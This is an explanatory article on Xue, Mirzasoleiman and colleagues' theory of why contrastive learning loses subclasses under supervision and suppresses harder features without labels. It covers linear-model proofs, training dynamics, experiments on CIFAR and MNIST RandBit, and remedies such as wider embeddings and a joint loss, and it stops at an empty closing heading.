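# Baharan Mirzasoleiman and colleagues on why contrastive learning loses subclasses and harder features

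## What is contrastive learning, and what does it fail to learn?

Contrastive learning trains a machine-learning model by comparing examples. The model turns each input, such as a photograph, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts the model so that matched examples get similar embeddings and other examples get different ones. Engineers can reuse the embeddings for later tasks, often by adding only a simple classifier. The method works well in practice, but the embeddings sometimes lack information that a later task needs, even when the input clearly contained it.

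*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) is an attempt to explain which information goes missing and why. Yihao Xue, Siddharth Joshi, Eric Gan and Baharan Mirzasoleiman of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), wrote it with Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research and presented it at ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Mirzasoleiman, the last-named and senior author, leads the BigML research group at UCLA.

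### Two ways of matching, two failures

Unsupervised contrastive learning trains a model without labels, using randomly altered copies of each example. The alterations are called augmentations. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) lists blurring, colour distortion and random cropping as common ones for images. Augmenting a photograph of a golden retriever on a lawn twice might give a washed-out close-up of the head and a greenish picture of the whole dog. These two copies form a matched pair. Training pulls their embeddings together and pushes them away from the embeddings of other photographs, whether those show a bulldog or a truck.

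Supervised contrastive learning uses class labels. If the retriever and the bulldog are both labeled "dog", they now form a matched pair too, and only the truck counts as different. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) introduced a widely used loss of this kind (a loss is the score that training is meant to reduce). The paper describes the intended effect as closely aligned embeddings for everything in a class.

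Researchers usually test what an embedding contains by freezing the model and fitting a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers to a threshold. If no linear classifier can separate two kinds of input, the embedding does not encode their difference in an easily usable form.

By that test, supervised training is prone to class collapse, where the embeddings no longer distinguish subclasses within a class. Xue and colleagues' talk slides use dog breeds as an example. A model that learned from the label "dog" may give retrievers and bulldogs the same embedding, making it impossible to build a breed classifier on top of it.

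Unsupervised training has a different weakness, feature suppression, in which easy features that are irrelevant to the class keep the model from learning harder, relevant ones. A feature here is any property of the input that varies between examples. Both copies of the retriever photograph show a lawn as well as the dog. If the lawn is enough to match them and to tell them from other photographs, the model can do well at its training task while barely representing the dog.

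Colour is a well-known case. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which describes the unsupervised method SimCLR, conjectured that networks exploit the similar colours of two crops from one image, and recommended colour distortion to block that shortcut. In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) controlled the competition between features by attaching a random integer to each image as extra channels, identical in both copies. They found that a few bits could suppress the learning of the image's real content or stop it altogether. The effect also appears with less artificial features. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) reports that after contrastive training on small photographs overlaid with handwritten digits, linear classifiers identified the digits well but the photographed objects less well.

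Better augmentations are not always available, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may matter for another. Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, give the example of a digit over a background object. Removing the background would help a model that has to read the digit but harm one that has to name the object.

### What theory said before 2023

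The main result on class collapse came from Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*. They assumed classes of equal size and a model powerful enough to place each training example's embedding anywhere on a sphere. Under those conditions, the supervised loss reaches its minimum exactly when every class shrinks to a single point and the points are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle when there are three classes. In practice, a ResNet-18, a standard image network, came close to the theoretical minimum on the CIFAR-10 photographs, reaching a loss of 824.731 against 824.487. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) later proved the same kind of collapse for a related supervised loss.

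These theorems apply only to the training examples. A model that can place each training photograph anywhere might place a new one almost anywhere, so the theorems don't show whether it will map new photographs of two dogs of different breeds to the same point.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Balanced*, proved a result about how models that have collapsed their training classes perform on new data. They counted a simple classifier on the embeddings as wrong unless it favoured the correct subclass by a set margin, and showed that its error approaches the maximum as the data grow. This qualifies the claim by Xue and colleagues that no theory of class collapse at test time existed. But the bound requires a family of models whose complexity is low relative to the number of training examples in each subclass, which roughly assumes that behaviour on the training set carries over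 to new data. This assumption leaves out an important case because, as Chen, Fu and colleagues point out, large networks can memorize random noise.

There were two conflicting explanations for feature suppression. Li and colleagues blamed poor optimization, arguing that models suppress features because training gets stuck. A short embedding has to drop some information about the input. Padding the best arrangement of short embeddings with zeros makes each embedding longer but changes none of the comparisons between them, so the loss stays the same. Li and colleagues proved that, under a technical condition, the padded arrangement is a local minimum or a saddle point of the loss for longer embeddings, and training can stall at either. The loss there is also very near the best possible, because the optimal loss hardly improves once embeddings have more than about 200 numbers.

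Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, showed that a model can fail to learn a feature even when training doesn't get stuck. They say a model suppresses a feature if the distribution of its embeddings is the same whatever value the feature takes, and distinguishes the feature if different values lead to embeddings in separate regions. They assumed an idealized loss that compares each example with unlimited others, and features that vary independently and uniformly. Under these assumptions, they proved that for any chosen feature, there is a model that suppresses it and another that distinguishes it, and both reach the exact minimum of the loss, so better optimization alone could not rule out suppression.

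Their experiments are consistent with this. Among 33 models trained on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, those with a lower loss tended to be better at recognising colour and worse at recognising shape and texture.

This theorem covers the whole distribution of inputs, unlike that of Graf and colleagues. It still cannot predict what a trained model will do with new data, because it shows only that both kinds of solution exist. Earlier work on class collapse and feature suppression had not explained which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

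### Fluffy dogs on grass

Xue and colleagues looked for that account in an artificial world simple enough to solve exactly. An input x is a list of d numbers, made of a meaningful part and noise:

x = u + ξ, with u = yφ₁v₁ + (sφ₂ + μ)v₂ + ρφₖvₖ

The v's are perpendicular directions of length one, and each φ is the strength of a feature. The class feature is v₁, with y = +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. The subclass feature is v₂, with s = +1 for fluffy animals and −1 for the rest. Each example also has one irrelevant feature, picked at random from v₃ to v_K. If it is v₃, ρ = +1 means grass and −1 means forest. The constant μ lets fluffiness have a non-zero average. If μ is zero, a fluffy dog on grass is φ₁v₁ + φ₂v₂ + φ₃v₃, and a non-fluffy cat in a forest is the same vector with every sign reversed.

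All combinations occur equally often in the training set, so the background carries no information about the animal. A spurious feature, by contrast, is correlated with the label in training.

The noise ξ is a fixed amount σ along one of the d directions, chosen at random. Augmentation makes m copies of each of the n original examples, keeping u and drawing new noise for each copy. The theorems require d to be much larger than (mn)², the square of the number of training copies. With so many directions, it is very likely that no two copies share a noise direction and that no copy's noise falls along a feature's direction. Each training copy then has its own noise direction, which a new example almost certainly doesn't share.

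This condition is hard to meet. With 1,000 examples and five copies of each, (mn)² is 25 million, but a simulation that Xue and colleagues ran with those numbers had only 2,000 input dimensions.

The model is linear, f(x) = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights that turns d input numbers into p embedding numbers and b is a constant shift. The length of Wv, the weight on a feature v, measures how strongly the model responds to that feature. If Wv₂ is zero, making an animal fluffier does not change its embedding. Neural networks have no such direct measure, so Mirzasoleiman and colleagues relied on experiments for them.

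### What the loss rewards

Both versions of training use the spectral contrastive loss, whose unsupervised form comes from HaoChen and colleagues:

Loss = −2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

The dot is the inner product, which is large when two embeddings are long and point the same way, and zero when they are perpendicular. In the first term, x and x⁺ are a matched pair, meaning two copies of the same example in the unsupervised version and any two copies from the same class in the supervised one. This term rewards matched embeddings for pointing the same way, and on its own it would reward lengthening them without limit. The second term is identical in both versions. It takes x and x⁻ independently from the whole set of training copies and penalizes any nonzero inner product, positive or negative, so it favours perpendicular embeddings. Some of these random pairs are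 matched, so the penalty also limits the embeddings' lengths.

For two classes of equal size, Xue and colleagues rewrite the supervised loss, up to a constant, as the average squared gap between each pair's inner product and a target. The target is 2 for a pair from the same class and 0 for any other pair. A perfect fit gives every training embedding a squared length of 2. Two embeddings of that length whose inner product is also 2 must be the same vector, so each class collapses to a single vector on the training set.

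### Many minimizers, and the smallest one

The training copies span at most mn of the d input dimensions. Changing W in the remaining directions doesn't change any training embedding, so it can't change the loss.

For example, suppose a linear model has two inputs and one output, the only training example is (1, 1), and the loss is lowest when the output is 2. Weights of (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all achieve the lowest loss, but on a new input (1, 0) they give outputs of 1, 2 and 5.

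The minimum-norm minimizer is the setting with the smallest sum of squares among those that reach the lowest loss. In the toy case it is (1, 1), whose squares add up to 2, compared with 4 and 34 for the others. In the full model, it puts no weight on directions that don't appear in the training data.

It also has an exact formula, which makes proofs easier. For the supervised loss, WᵀW = M†M⁺M†, where M describes how the training inputs vary together, M⁺ does the same for the class averages, and † is a form of matrix inverse that returns zero wherever there are no data. The formula absorbs b into W by giving every input an extra entry of 1. It gives the weight on any feature, and the supervised solution turns out to collapse classes on new data as well, which other minimizers don't necessarily do.

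Simplicity bias gives a reason beyond convenience to single out this solution. It is the tendency of gradient-based training to find simpler solutions among those that fit the data. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, changes the weights in small steps that each reduce the loss. Researchers have found in several settings that it ends up at solutions that are simple by some measure, though they disagree on the measure. The BigML group's web summary of *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* gives minimum norm as one example of a simple solution.

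That choice has some support. Fitting inner products to targets is a form of matrix factorization, and Xue and colleagues cite a 2017 result that gradient descent on such problems finds the smallest-norm answer under certain conditions. They also cite later work suggesting that, for networks with two or more layers, rank (the number of independent directions a matrix uses) may better describe which solutions gradient descent favors. The theorems about minimum-norm solutions hold either way, but Xue and colleagues conjecture, rather than prove, that gradient descent tends toward those solutions.

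## Why does supervised contrastive learning lose subclasses?

Xue and colleagues prove that in their linear model, every minimizer of the supervised loss maps all the training data in a class to a single embedding. Each augmented copy of a training example has its own noise direction, so the model has enough freedom to map every copy exactly to its target.

One might expect new examples to collapse as well, but this doesn't follow.

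### A minimizer that keeps the subclasses

Xue and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the loss has a minimizer with substantial weight on the subclass feature. A linear classifier can predict the subclass almost perfectly from this minimizer's embeddings of new examples. The minimizer cancels the subclass signal in the training data using noise that new examples lack.

For example, suppose the training set contains only two dogs. The fluffy one has a fluffiness of 1 and a noise value of 1 in entry A of its input. The other has a fluffiness of −1 and a noise value of 1 in entry B. Now add a number to the embedding that equals fluffiness minus entry A plus entry B. The first dog gets 1 − 1 = 0 and the second gets −1 + 1 = 0, so the new number doesn't change the training loss. But new dogs with their noise in entry C get 1 if they are fluffy and −1 if they aren't.

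In the full model, this fails only if a new example's noise is in the same direction as the noise in some training copy. The probability of that is at most about mn/d, where mn is the number of training copies and d is the number of input dimensions.

The cancellation requires large weights. If the noise in the two-dog example were 0.1 instead of 1, the weights on entries A and B would have to be ten times larger. Each additional training copy also needs its own cancelling weight.

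The proof makes this precise. It takes the part of the subclass direction v₂ that lies outside the span of the training data. This part, l, is very short, with a length of about σ/√(mn), where σ is the size of the noise. To get a response to fluffiness that doesn't shrink as the data grow, the proof adds the weights

a = (mn/σ²) l

to the minimum-norm solution. Their length is about √(mn)/σ. With 1,000 examples, five copies of each, σ = 2 and features of strength 1, that is about 35, so the squares of the added weights sum to about 1,250. The squared weights of the minimum-norm minimizer sum to only about 2. More training data makes the gap wider, because there is more noise to cancel.

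### Why the minimum-norm minimizer ignores the subclass

The minimum-norm minimizer puts no weight on directions outside the span of the training data, so it can't use this cancellation. When average fluffiness is zero, its weights are combinations of two vectors, the average dog and the average cat. Half the dogs are fluffy and half are not, so the average dog has zero fluffiness, and so does the average cat. These weights therefore don't respond to fluffiness.

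Xue and colleagues therefore show that the weight on the subclass feature is exactly zero, and no linear classifier on the embeddings can predict the subclass of a new example better than by guessing. The model still learns the class feature. The weight being exactly zero depends on the data being balanced, because if dogs were mostly fluffy and cats mostly not, the two averages would differ in fluffiness.

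The result is slightly weaker when average fluffiness, μ, is not zero. Both class averages then contain some fluffiness, but the model can represent what all animals have in common through its constant shift b, which is the same for fluffy and non-fluffy animals. The weight on fluffiness is at most a constant times σ/√(mn), which is about 0.03 with the numbers above, and it approaches zero as the training set grows.

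Xue and colleagues consider this equally severe in practice, but the theorem only limits the size of the subclass signal. A linear classifier can multiply a small difference by a large weight, and in this model the noise in a new example almost never reaches the embedding, where it could obscure that difference.

### Gradient descent learns the subclass first

These theorems describe minimizers, not how training reaches them. For that, Xue and colleagues studied gradient descent from small random weights. Each step changes the weights by

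4η(WM⁺ − WMWᵀWM)

where η is the learning rate, and M⁺ and M again describe the variation of the class averages and of the individual training copies.

The second term contains W three times, so it is negligible while the weights are tiny. The first term makes W grow along the main directions of M⁺. There are two of these. One is the average of all animals, with strength 1 + μ², where the 1 comes from the constant input entry that stands in for b. The other is the difference between dogs and cats, with strength φ₁², where φ₁ is the strength of the class feature. (Both strengths also include a negligible contribution from noise.)

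At each step, the component of W along a direction grows by a factor of 1 plus 4η times that direction's strength. In Xue and colleagues' simulation, μ and φ₁ were 1 and η was 0.05, which gives factors of 1.4 for the average animal and 1.2 for the difference between classes. If the second term stayed negligible for 20 steps, the component along the average animal would grow about 840-fold and the component along the class difference about 38-fold.

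If μ is not zero, the average animal is partly fluffy, so the model starts responding to fluffiness. Suppose μ = 1 and the subclass feature has strength 1. Then a fluffy animal has a fluffiness of 2 and a non-fluffy one has 0. A model that responds equally to the constant entry and to fluffiness outputs 3 for the fluffy animal and 1 for the non-fluffy one, so it separates the subclasses even though it learned fluffiness only because animals are fluffy on average.

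Xue and colleagues prove that this happens if 1 + μ² is greater than φ₁² and both the noise and the starting weights are small. At some point early in training, the weight on the subclass feature is substantial and a linear classifier can identify the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. The number of steps needed to reach this point grows only logarithmically as the starting weights shrink. If μ is zero, the class averages contain no fluffiness, so the first term cannot amplify it.

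### Then the model unlearns it

By epoch 45 of the simulation, the model had separated the embeddings of test examples into all four combinations of class and subclass. The two subclasses within each class then merged. The weight on the class feature stayed high while the weight on the subclass feature fell.

Xue and colleagues sketch an explanation but do not prove it. The second term of the update grows with the weights and opposes directions in which individual examples vary. Early in the simulation, the first term was far larger than the second. The ratio between them then fell, reaching about 1 almost exactly when the weight on fluffiness peaked, and stayed there.

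From then on, the second term can reverse the effect of the first. Fluffiness varies between individual animals, so it is stronger in M (μ² + φ₂², where φ₂ is the strength of the subclass feature) than in M⁺ (μ²). The combined update therefore reduces the weight on fluffiness.

The outputs of 3 and 1 illustrate the same point. The loss is lowest when a fluffy and a non-fluffy dog have the same embedding, and the model can do this by moving weight from fluffiness to the constant entry.

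The class feature's weight levels off instead of falling. Xue and colleagues attribute this to a stronger correlation with M⁺ than with M, but in their data model the feature has the same strength, φ₁², in both matrices. Equal strength is still enough to keep the weight from falling.

A similar rise and fall occurs in a neural network. Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 categories grouped into 20 superclasses. They used only the superclass labels, and the standard supervised contrastive loss instead of the spectral one in the theorems. To measure what the embeddings contained, they fitted linear classifiers for the 100 original categories and tested them on new photographs.

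Average subclass accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, with some individual subclasses reaching around 80%, and then fell to a low level, while superclass accuracy did not drop. In a separate comparison of losses on the same dataset, supervised contrastive training gave a subclass accuracy of 26.11%. Picking at random among the five subclasses of the correct superclass would give 20%, so the network had lost most of the distinctions within superclasses but probably not all of them.

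### Is simplicity bias the cause?

From these results, Xue and colleagues conjecture that the simplicity bias of gradient descent makes the model unlearn subclass features. They proved that the model learns these features early, but only observed that it later unlearns them. In their web summary, they leave a theory of why this happens to future research.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the conjecture than it appears. With 5,000 training copies in only 2,000 dimensions, many copies must share a noise direction, which the theorems assume doesn't happen. Suppose a fluffy dog and a non-fluffy dog share both a noise direction and a background. Their inputs then differ only in fluffiness, so a linear model can't give them the same embedding unless it ignores fluffiness. The noise-cancelling minimizer was therefore not available in the simulation. The run shows that gradient descent can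 learn a feature and then unlearn it, but not that it converges to the simpler of two equally good solutions.

Another difficulty is that researchers still disagreed in 2023 about whether "simpler" means a smaller norm or a lower rank. The norm is usually the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. For WᵀW, it equals the sum of the squared weights in W.

Later work has made a general rule based on norms look unlikely. *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024) proves that in some problems of filling in a partly known matrix, gradient descent can send every norm towards infinity while the rank falls towards its minimum, with a probability of at least one half over the random starting weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the conjecture that gradient descent always finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm is false in full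 generality.

In *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024) found that the solution gradient descent reaches depends on which matrix entries are known. They call the known entries connected if you can get from any one to any other by moving between known entries in the same row or column. In their experiments with small starting weights, gradient descent found the lowest-rank solution when the entries were connected, and the solution with the smallest nuclear norm when they formed separate, completely filled blocks.

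These results don't transfer directly to contrastive learning, where the matrix has no missing entries because every pair of training copies has a target. There, the freedom comes from input directions in which the training data have no component.

The dispute doesn't matter for the linear model. Both terms of the update end in M or M⁺, so gradient descent only changes the weights within the span of the training data. It can't build the large cancelling weights, which lie outside that span. Within the span, the condition for the lowest loss determines WᵀW. So if gradient descent starts from tiny weights and reaches the lowest loss, it must end up close to the minimum-norm minimizer. That minimizer also has the lowest rank, 2, while the noise-cancelling solution has rank 3.

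Xue and colleagues don't make this argument, and it still needs a proof that gradient descent reaches the lowest loss. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) cites such a guarantee for the related problem of splitting a fully known matrix into two separate factors, where gradient descent with small enough steps reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point. With a similar guarantee for the contrastive loss, the argument would explain the unlearning in the linear model without a general theory of simplicity bias.

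The argument doesn't extend to networks such as ResNet-18, whose inner layers also change during training. The conjecture remains open for these networks. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) still describes the precise mechanism of collapse as "not yet fully understood".

### Subclasses that survive in small differences

Other experiments show that networks can keep subclass information even when their embeddings appear to have collapsed. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the five labels by ordinary classification, not contrastive learning, and examined the output of its last hidden layer, which serves as an embedding.

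By the usual measures, these embeddings collapsed into five clusters. Yang and colleagues then projected each merged class's training embeddings into two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tends to keep close neighbours together, and split each class in two with a clustering algorithm. They trained a linear classifier on the original embeddings, using the resulting ten groups as labels. With the best matching of groups to classes, the classifier identified the ten original classes in test photographs with more than 93% accuracy, about as well as a network trained on all ten labels.

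By Xue and colleagues' standard, this network had not collapsed, because a linear classifier could still tell the subclasses apart on new data. That doesn't contradict their theorems, which concern exact minimizers of a different loss in a linear model. Yang and colleagues tried nine combinations of training settings, and in six of them the network labeled every training example correctly. But the loss can keep falling after that, so the network need not have reached the minimum, where collapse would be complete.

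The surviving differences between subclasses were small compared with the distances between merged classes, and the clustering worked because it was run on each merged class separately. The differences were still visible after 1,000 epochs, so gradient descent probably doesn't always erase subclasses within a normal training run.

Yang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data from four clusters with two labels, keeps clusters with the same label apart. Their proof covers a limited number of training steps, while the network's responses are still small. It is therefore closer to Xue and colleagues' result on early learning than to evidence that the separation lasts.

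How much subclass structure remains seems to depend on the labels and the network architecture. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 by ordinary classification on the official CIFAR-100 superclasses, the same labels that Xue and colleagues used. The network mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When Yang and colleagues instead grouped the 100 categories at random, the network separated the categories much better. On the merged CIFAR-10 classes, a DenseNet also kept the finer structure, but a VGG network did not.

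## Why does unsupervised contrastive learning lose harder features, and which remedies help?

Unsupervised training doesn't push the model to merge fluffy and non-fluffy dogs. Each example only has to match its own copies, so any feature the copies share helps distinguish that example from others. In Xue and colleagues' linear model, all these features help equally, but a small embedding can't hold them all.

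### Equal benefits, unequal costs

Suppose that one number in the embedding responds to a single feature. If the feature has variance λ across the training data and the weight on it is w, the number has variance s = w²λ. Two copies of an example have the same value of the feature, so the matching term contributes −2s to the loss. The penalty on random pairs contributes s². The total is

s² − 2s

which is lowest at s = 1, where it equals −1.

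A low-variance feature lowers the loss by exactly as much as a high-variance one, provided the model amplifies it until s is 1. But that requires w² = 1/λ, so the weight must be larger for features with lower variance. The minimum-norm minimizer therefore fills a p-dimensional embedding with the p directions of largest variance.

Xue and colleagues prove that if the class feature isn't one of those p directions, the minimum-norm minimizer puts no weight on it. They also prove that another minimizer with the same loss learns it.

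This example has four features and an embedding of four numbers, and it ignores noise. The constant input entry that stands in for the shift b also takes up one of the embedding's four dimensions.

| Direction | Variance | Squared weight needed |
|---|---|---|
| First background (grass or forest) | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| Constant entry | 1 | 1 |
| Subclass (fluffy or not) | 1 | 1 |
| Second background (sofa or carpet) | 0.72 | 1.39 |
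| Class (dog or cat) | 0.64 | 1.56 |

Any four of the five features give a loss of −4. The squared weights sum to 4.17 when the class is left out, and to 4.34 when the second background is left out instead. The minimum-norm minimizer therefore learns whether the animal is on a sofa or a carpet, but not whether it is a dog or a cat. With five numbers, the embedding can hold all five features, and the loss falls to −5.

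### Strong features come first in training

To see whether training leads to this minimizer, Xue and colleagues ran gradient descent on the linear model with p equal to the number of features. They fixed the variance of the class feature at 0.64, gave all but one of the other features a larger variance, and gradually increased the variance of the last one. The weight on the class feature, averaged over ten runs, dropped once the last feature's variance passed 0.64. When the two variances were equal, gradient descent could learn either feature.

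The growth of the weights suggests why. Tiny weights grow as they do in supervised training, except that the strength of a feature, which sets their growth, is now its variance. With the same learning rate of 0.05, each step multiplies the weight on the second background by 1.144 and the weight on the class by 1.128, so after 50 steps the background weight has grown about twice as much. Once the stronger features have filled the embedding, swapping one of them for the class feature wouldn't lower the loss, so training doesn't push the weights toward that swap.

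In *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Simon, Knutins and colleagues found a similar order in Barlow Twins, a related method that also trains on pairs of altered copies. They solved the training of a linearized model that applies to infinitely wide networks. Starting from small weights, the model learns its embedding one dimension at a time, beginning with the patterns that are strongest across the paired copies. The researchers saw the same separate steps in deep ResNets trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and a third method, VICReg.

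Their result makes it more plausible that real networks also fill their embeddings with the strongest patterns first. It doesn't show that those patterns are irrelevant to the class; that depends on the images and the augmentations.

### Larger embeddings

The obvious remedy is to make the embedding large enough to represent every feature. Xue and colleagues tested this on RandBit datasets, which use Chen, Luo and Li's method of attaching a random integer to each image. More bits allow more possible integers, which makes the images easier to tell apart by their integers alone.

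On handwritten digits (MNIST RandBit), adding bits made digit recognition worse at a given embedding size. Enlarging the embedding generally improved recognition, but it didn't solve the problem at 15 bits. Fifteen bits give 32,768 possible integers for MNIST's 60,000 training images, so the integer alone nearly identifies each image.

Xue and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR photographs, with two random bits for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. Widths of 4, 64 and 128 correspond to embeddings of 32, 512 and 1,024 numbers.

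| Width | CIFAR-10 RandBit, class | CIFAR-10 RandBit, subclass | CIFAR-100 RandBit, class | CIFAR-100 RandBit, subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 86.73% | 34.38% | 23.53% | 11.67% |
| 64 | 96.82% | 71.96% | 52.32% | 34.11% |
| 128 | 97.65% | 76.69% | 57.40% | 38.51% |

For CIFAR-10, "class" must mean the two-way split between vehicles and animals, and "subclass" must mean the ten original categories. The paper's appendix describes them the other way round, but the narrowest network's accuracy of 86.73% only makes sense for the two-way task.

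The large gains don't all come from the larger embedding. Xue and colleagues' talk slides label the widths as embedding sizes, but a wider ResNet has more filters in every layer, which makes the whole network more capable. Two random bits can take only four values, so they needn't crowd out other features even in an embedding of 32 numbers. Training the same networks on photographs without the random bits would show how much of the improvement is unrelated to suppression, but the paper doesn't make this comparison.

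As a partial control, Xue and colleagues kept the width at 4 and made only the network's last block 16 times wider, which gives a 512-dimensional embedding, the same size as at width 64. Class accuracy on CIFAR-10 RandBit rose from 86.73% to 94.09%, and subclass accuracy rose from 34.38% to 58.12%. These gains are about 73% and 63% of those from widening the whole network to 64. The last block also does some of the processing, so these figures may overstate the effect of embedding size alone.

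### When no embedding is large enough

A second theorem covers a case where size doesn't help at all. Suppose the task is to recognise digits, and every digit sits on its own coloured background. The augmentations distort the digit slightly but leave the background's colours unchanged. The model can then match augmented copies of an image perfectly by background, without using the digit.

In the linear model, Xue and colleagues represent this by allowing many more irrelevant features than the square of the number of examples, so that each example almost certainly has one that no other example shares. Augmentation adds a small random amount to the class and subclass features and slightly changes the noise, but doesn't change the irrelevant feature. They prove that the minimum-norm minimizer then puts zero weight on the class feature, however many dimensions the embedding has.

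For example, suppose two copies of one image have class features of 0.9 and 1.1. The lowest loss requires both copies to have the same embedding, which the background makes possible. Any response to the class feature would make their embeddings differ. In the theorem on class collapse, a model could cancel such differences using each copy's own noise direction. Here the copies of an example share most of their noise, so the model has too few separate directions to do this.

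Xue and colleagues present this as another effect of simplicity bias, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Under the theorem's assumptions, every minimizer ignores the class feature, so a different optimizer that also reached the lowest loss would fail in the same way. Any random change to the class feature, however small, brings its weight to zero at the exact minimum. But a real network stops short of that minimum and may still learn a feature that augmentation barely disturbs.

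The theorem fits what Li and colleagues had found with digits on colourful photographs, where larger embeddings didn't fix the suppression. It also suggests using augmentations that disturb the irrelevant feature as a remedy. Xue and colleagues report no experiments on better augmentations, so the support for this remedy comes from the theorem and earlier work such as SimCLR's colour distortion.

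Changing the training data can have a similar effect. Tonmoy (2026), in *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, studied a model that matches sound clips to written captions. After extra training on speech, its accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising emotions in speech fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. Reading out 2,048 numbers of the embedding instead of 1,024 closed only 18% of the gap in emotion recognition. (This used more of an embedding that the model had already learned, so it isn't a test of training with a larger one.)

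Training on 29,428 more clips whose captions mentioned emotions or emotional sounds made no difference either. The captions also described the scene, such as ducks near a shouting man, and the model could match most of them to their clips by the scene alone. Tonmoy then replaced the captions of the same clips with 16 standard ones that gave only the tone of voice. Emotion accuracy averaged 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% with the original captions. Tonmoy acknowledges that the new captions are in effect emotion labels, but the old ones contained much of the same information and didn't help. On a second set of recordings, with improvised speech, the gain was only about two points.

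### Scoring features by how well they survive augmentation

A newer method changes the loss instead. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, treat each image as a class of its own, with its altered copies as the members. When the directions of the embedding vary independently, the score that training maximizes is the sum over directions of

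B / (A + c)

where B is the variance between images, A is the variance between copies of the same image, and c is a small constant that keeps the ratio finite. A direction therefore scores well if it differs between images by much more than augmentation changes it.

Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear readout from an embedding of k numbers can recover the k features that survive augmentation best. The embedding must be scaled so that its numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance, those k features must survive clearly better than all the others, and the network must be able to represent them and reach the best possible score. But the recovered features need not be useful. In the example of digits on coloured backgrounds, the backgrounds survive augmentation best, so this method would need better augmentations too.

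The evidence so far is thin. In a simulation with two informative inputs and 16 noisy ones, a classifier using the new embeddings reached 85.30%, compared with 58.00% using SimCLR's, but Wu and colleagues report only one run. They also used the method to help diagnose a rare leukaemia from images of blood cells. It classified 18 of the 24 test patients correctly (75%), only two more than SimCLR (66.67%).

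### Combining the two losses

Labels offer another way to protect the class feature. The joint loss is a weighted sum:

Joint loss = β × supervised loss + (1 − β) × unsupervised loss

Xue and colleagues credit this combination to Islam and colleagues (2021), who found that models trained with both losses transferred better to new tasks than models trained with the supervised loss alone. Chen, Fu and colleagues had also combined the supervised loss with one that spreads out the examples within each class. Xue and colleagues added a theorem on which features the combination learns.

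The example with four features shows how it works. Matched pairs share the class feature whether they are copies of one animal or two different dogs, so both losses reward it in full. As before, it lowers the joint loss by 1, and so does the constant entry. Fluffiness and background average out across the animals in a class, so only the unsupervised part rewards them. Their contribution is

s² − 2(1 − β)s

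which is lowest at s = 1 − β, where it equals −(1 − β)². With β = 0.5, each of these features lowers the loss by only 0.25.

The constant entry and the class feature therefore take two of the four places. The other three features lower the loss equally, so the minimum-norm minimizer again keeps those with the highest variance. It keeps the first background (1.28) and fluffiness (1), and drops the second background (0.72). The representation would have lost fluffiness under the supervised loss alone and the class feature under the unsupervised loss alone.

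The constant entry and the class feature take up two of the p embedding dimensions, so the subclass feature generally survives if its variance is among the p − 2 largest of the remaining features. The proof uses this condition, although the inequalities printed in the theorem have slightly different indices. If both backgrounds had varied more than fluffiness, minimizing the joint loss would have kept them and lost fluffiness. Labels ensure that every minimizer keeps the class feature, but whether it also keeps the subclass feature still depends on simplicity bias and on having enough embedding dimensions.

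The joint loss clearly helped in experiments where only one of the two problems was present. On CIFAR-100, where the supervised loss merges subclasses, subclass accuracy rose from 26.11% to 41.37% with β = 0.8. On MNIST RandBit, where random bits suppress the digits, class accuracy rose from 61.21% with the unsupervised loss to 79.37% with β = 0.5.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100 RandBit, where both problems can occur together:

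| Training | Class accuracy | Subclass accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 61.10% | 28.13% |
| Unsupervised, width 64 | 52.32% | 34.11% |
| Unsupervised, width 128 | 57.40% | 38.51% |
| Joint, β = 0.8 | 63.94% | 35.72% |

Xue and colleagues compare the joint loss only with the supervised loss and the unsupervised loss at width 64, and it beats both on classes and subclasses. But in their results on embedding size, the wider unsupervised network does better than the joint loss on subclasses, though not on classes. They don't report a joint-loss result at width 128, so it isn't clear whether combining the two remedies works better than using either alone.

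The tables have no error bars either, and the joint loss beats the narrower unsupervised network by only 1.61 points on subclasses. Supervised training scored 2.02 points higher on subclasses with the random bit than without it, although the bit carries no useful information. If that difference is due to chance, the joint loss's lead could be too.

### How much of each loss?

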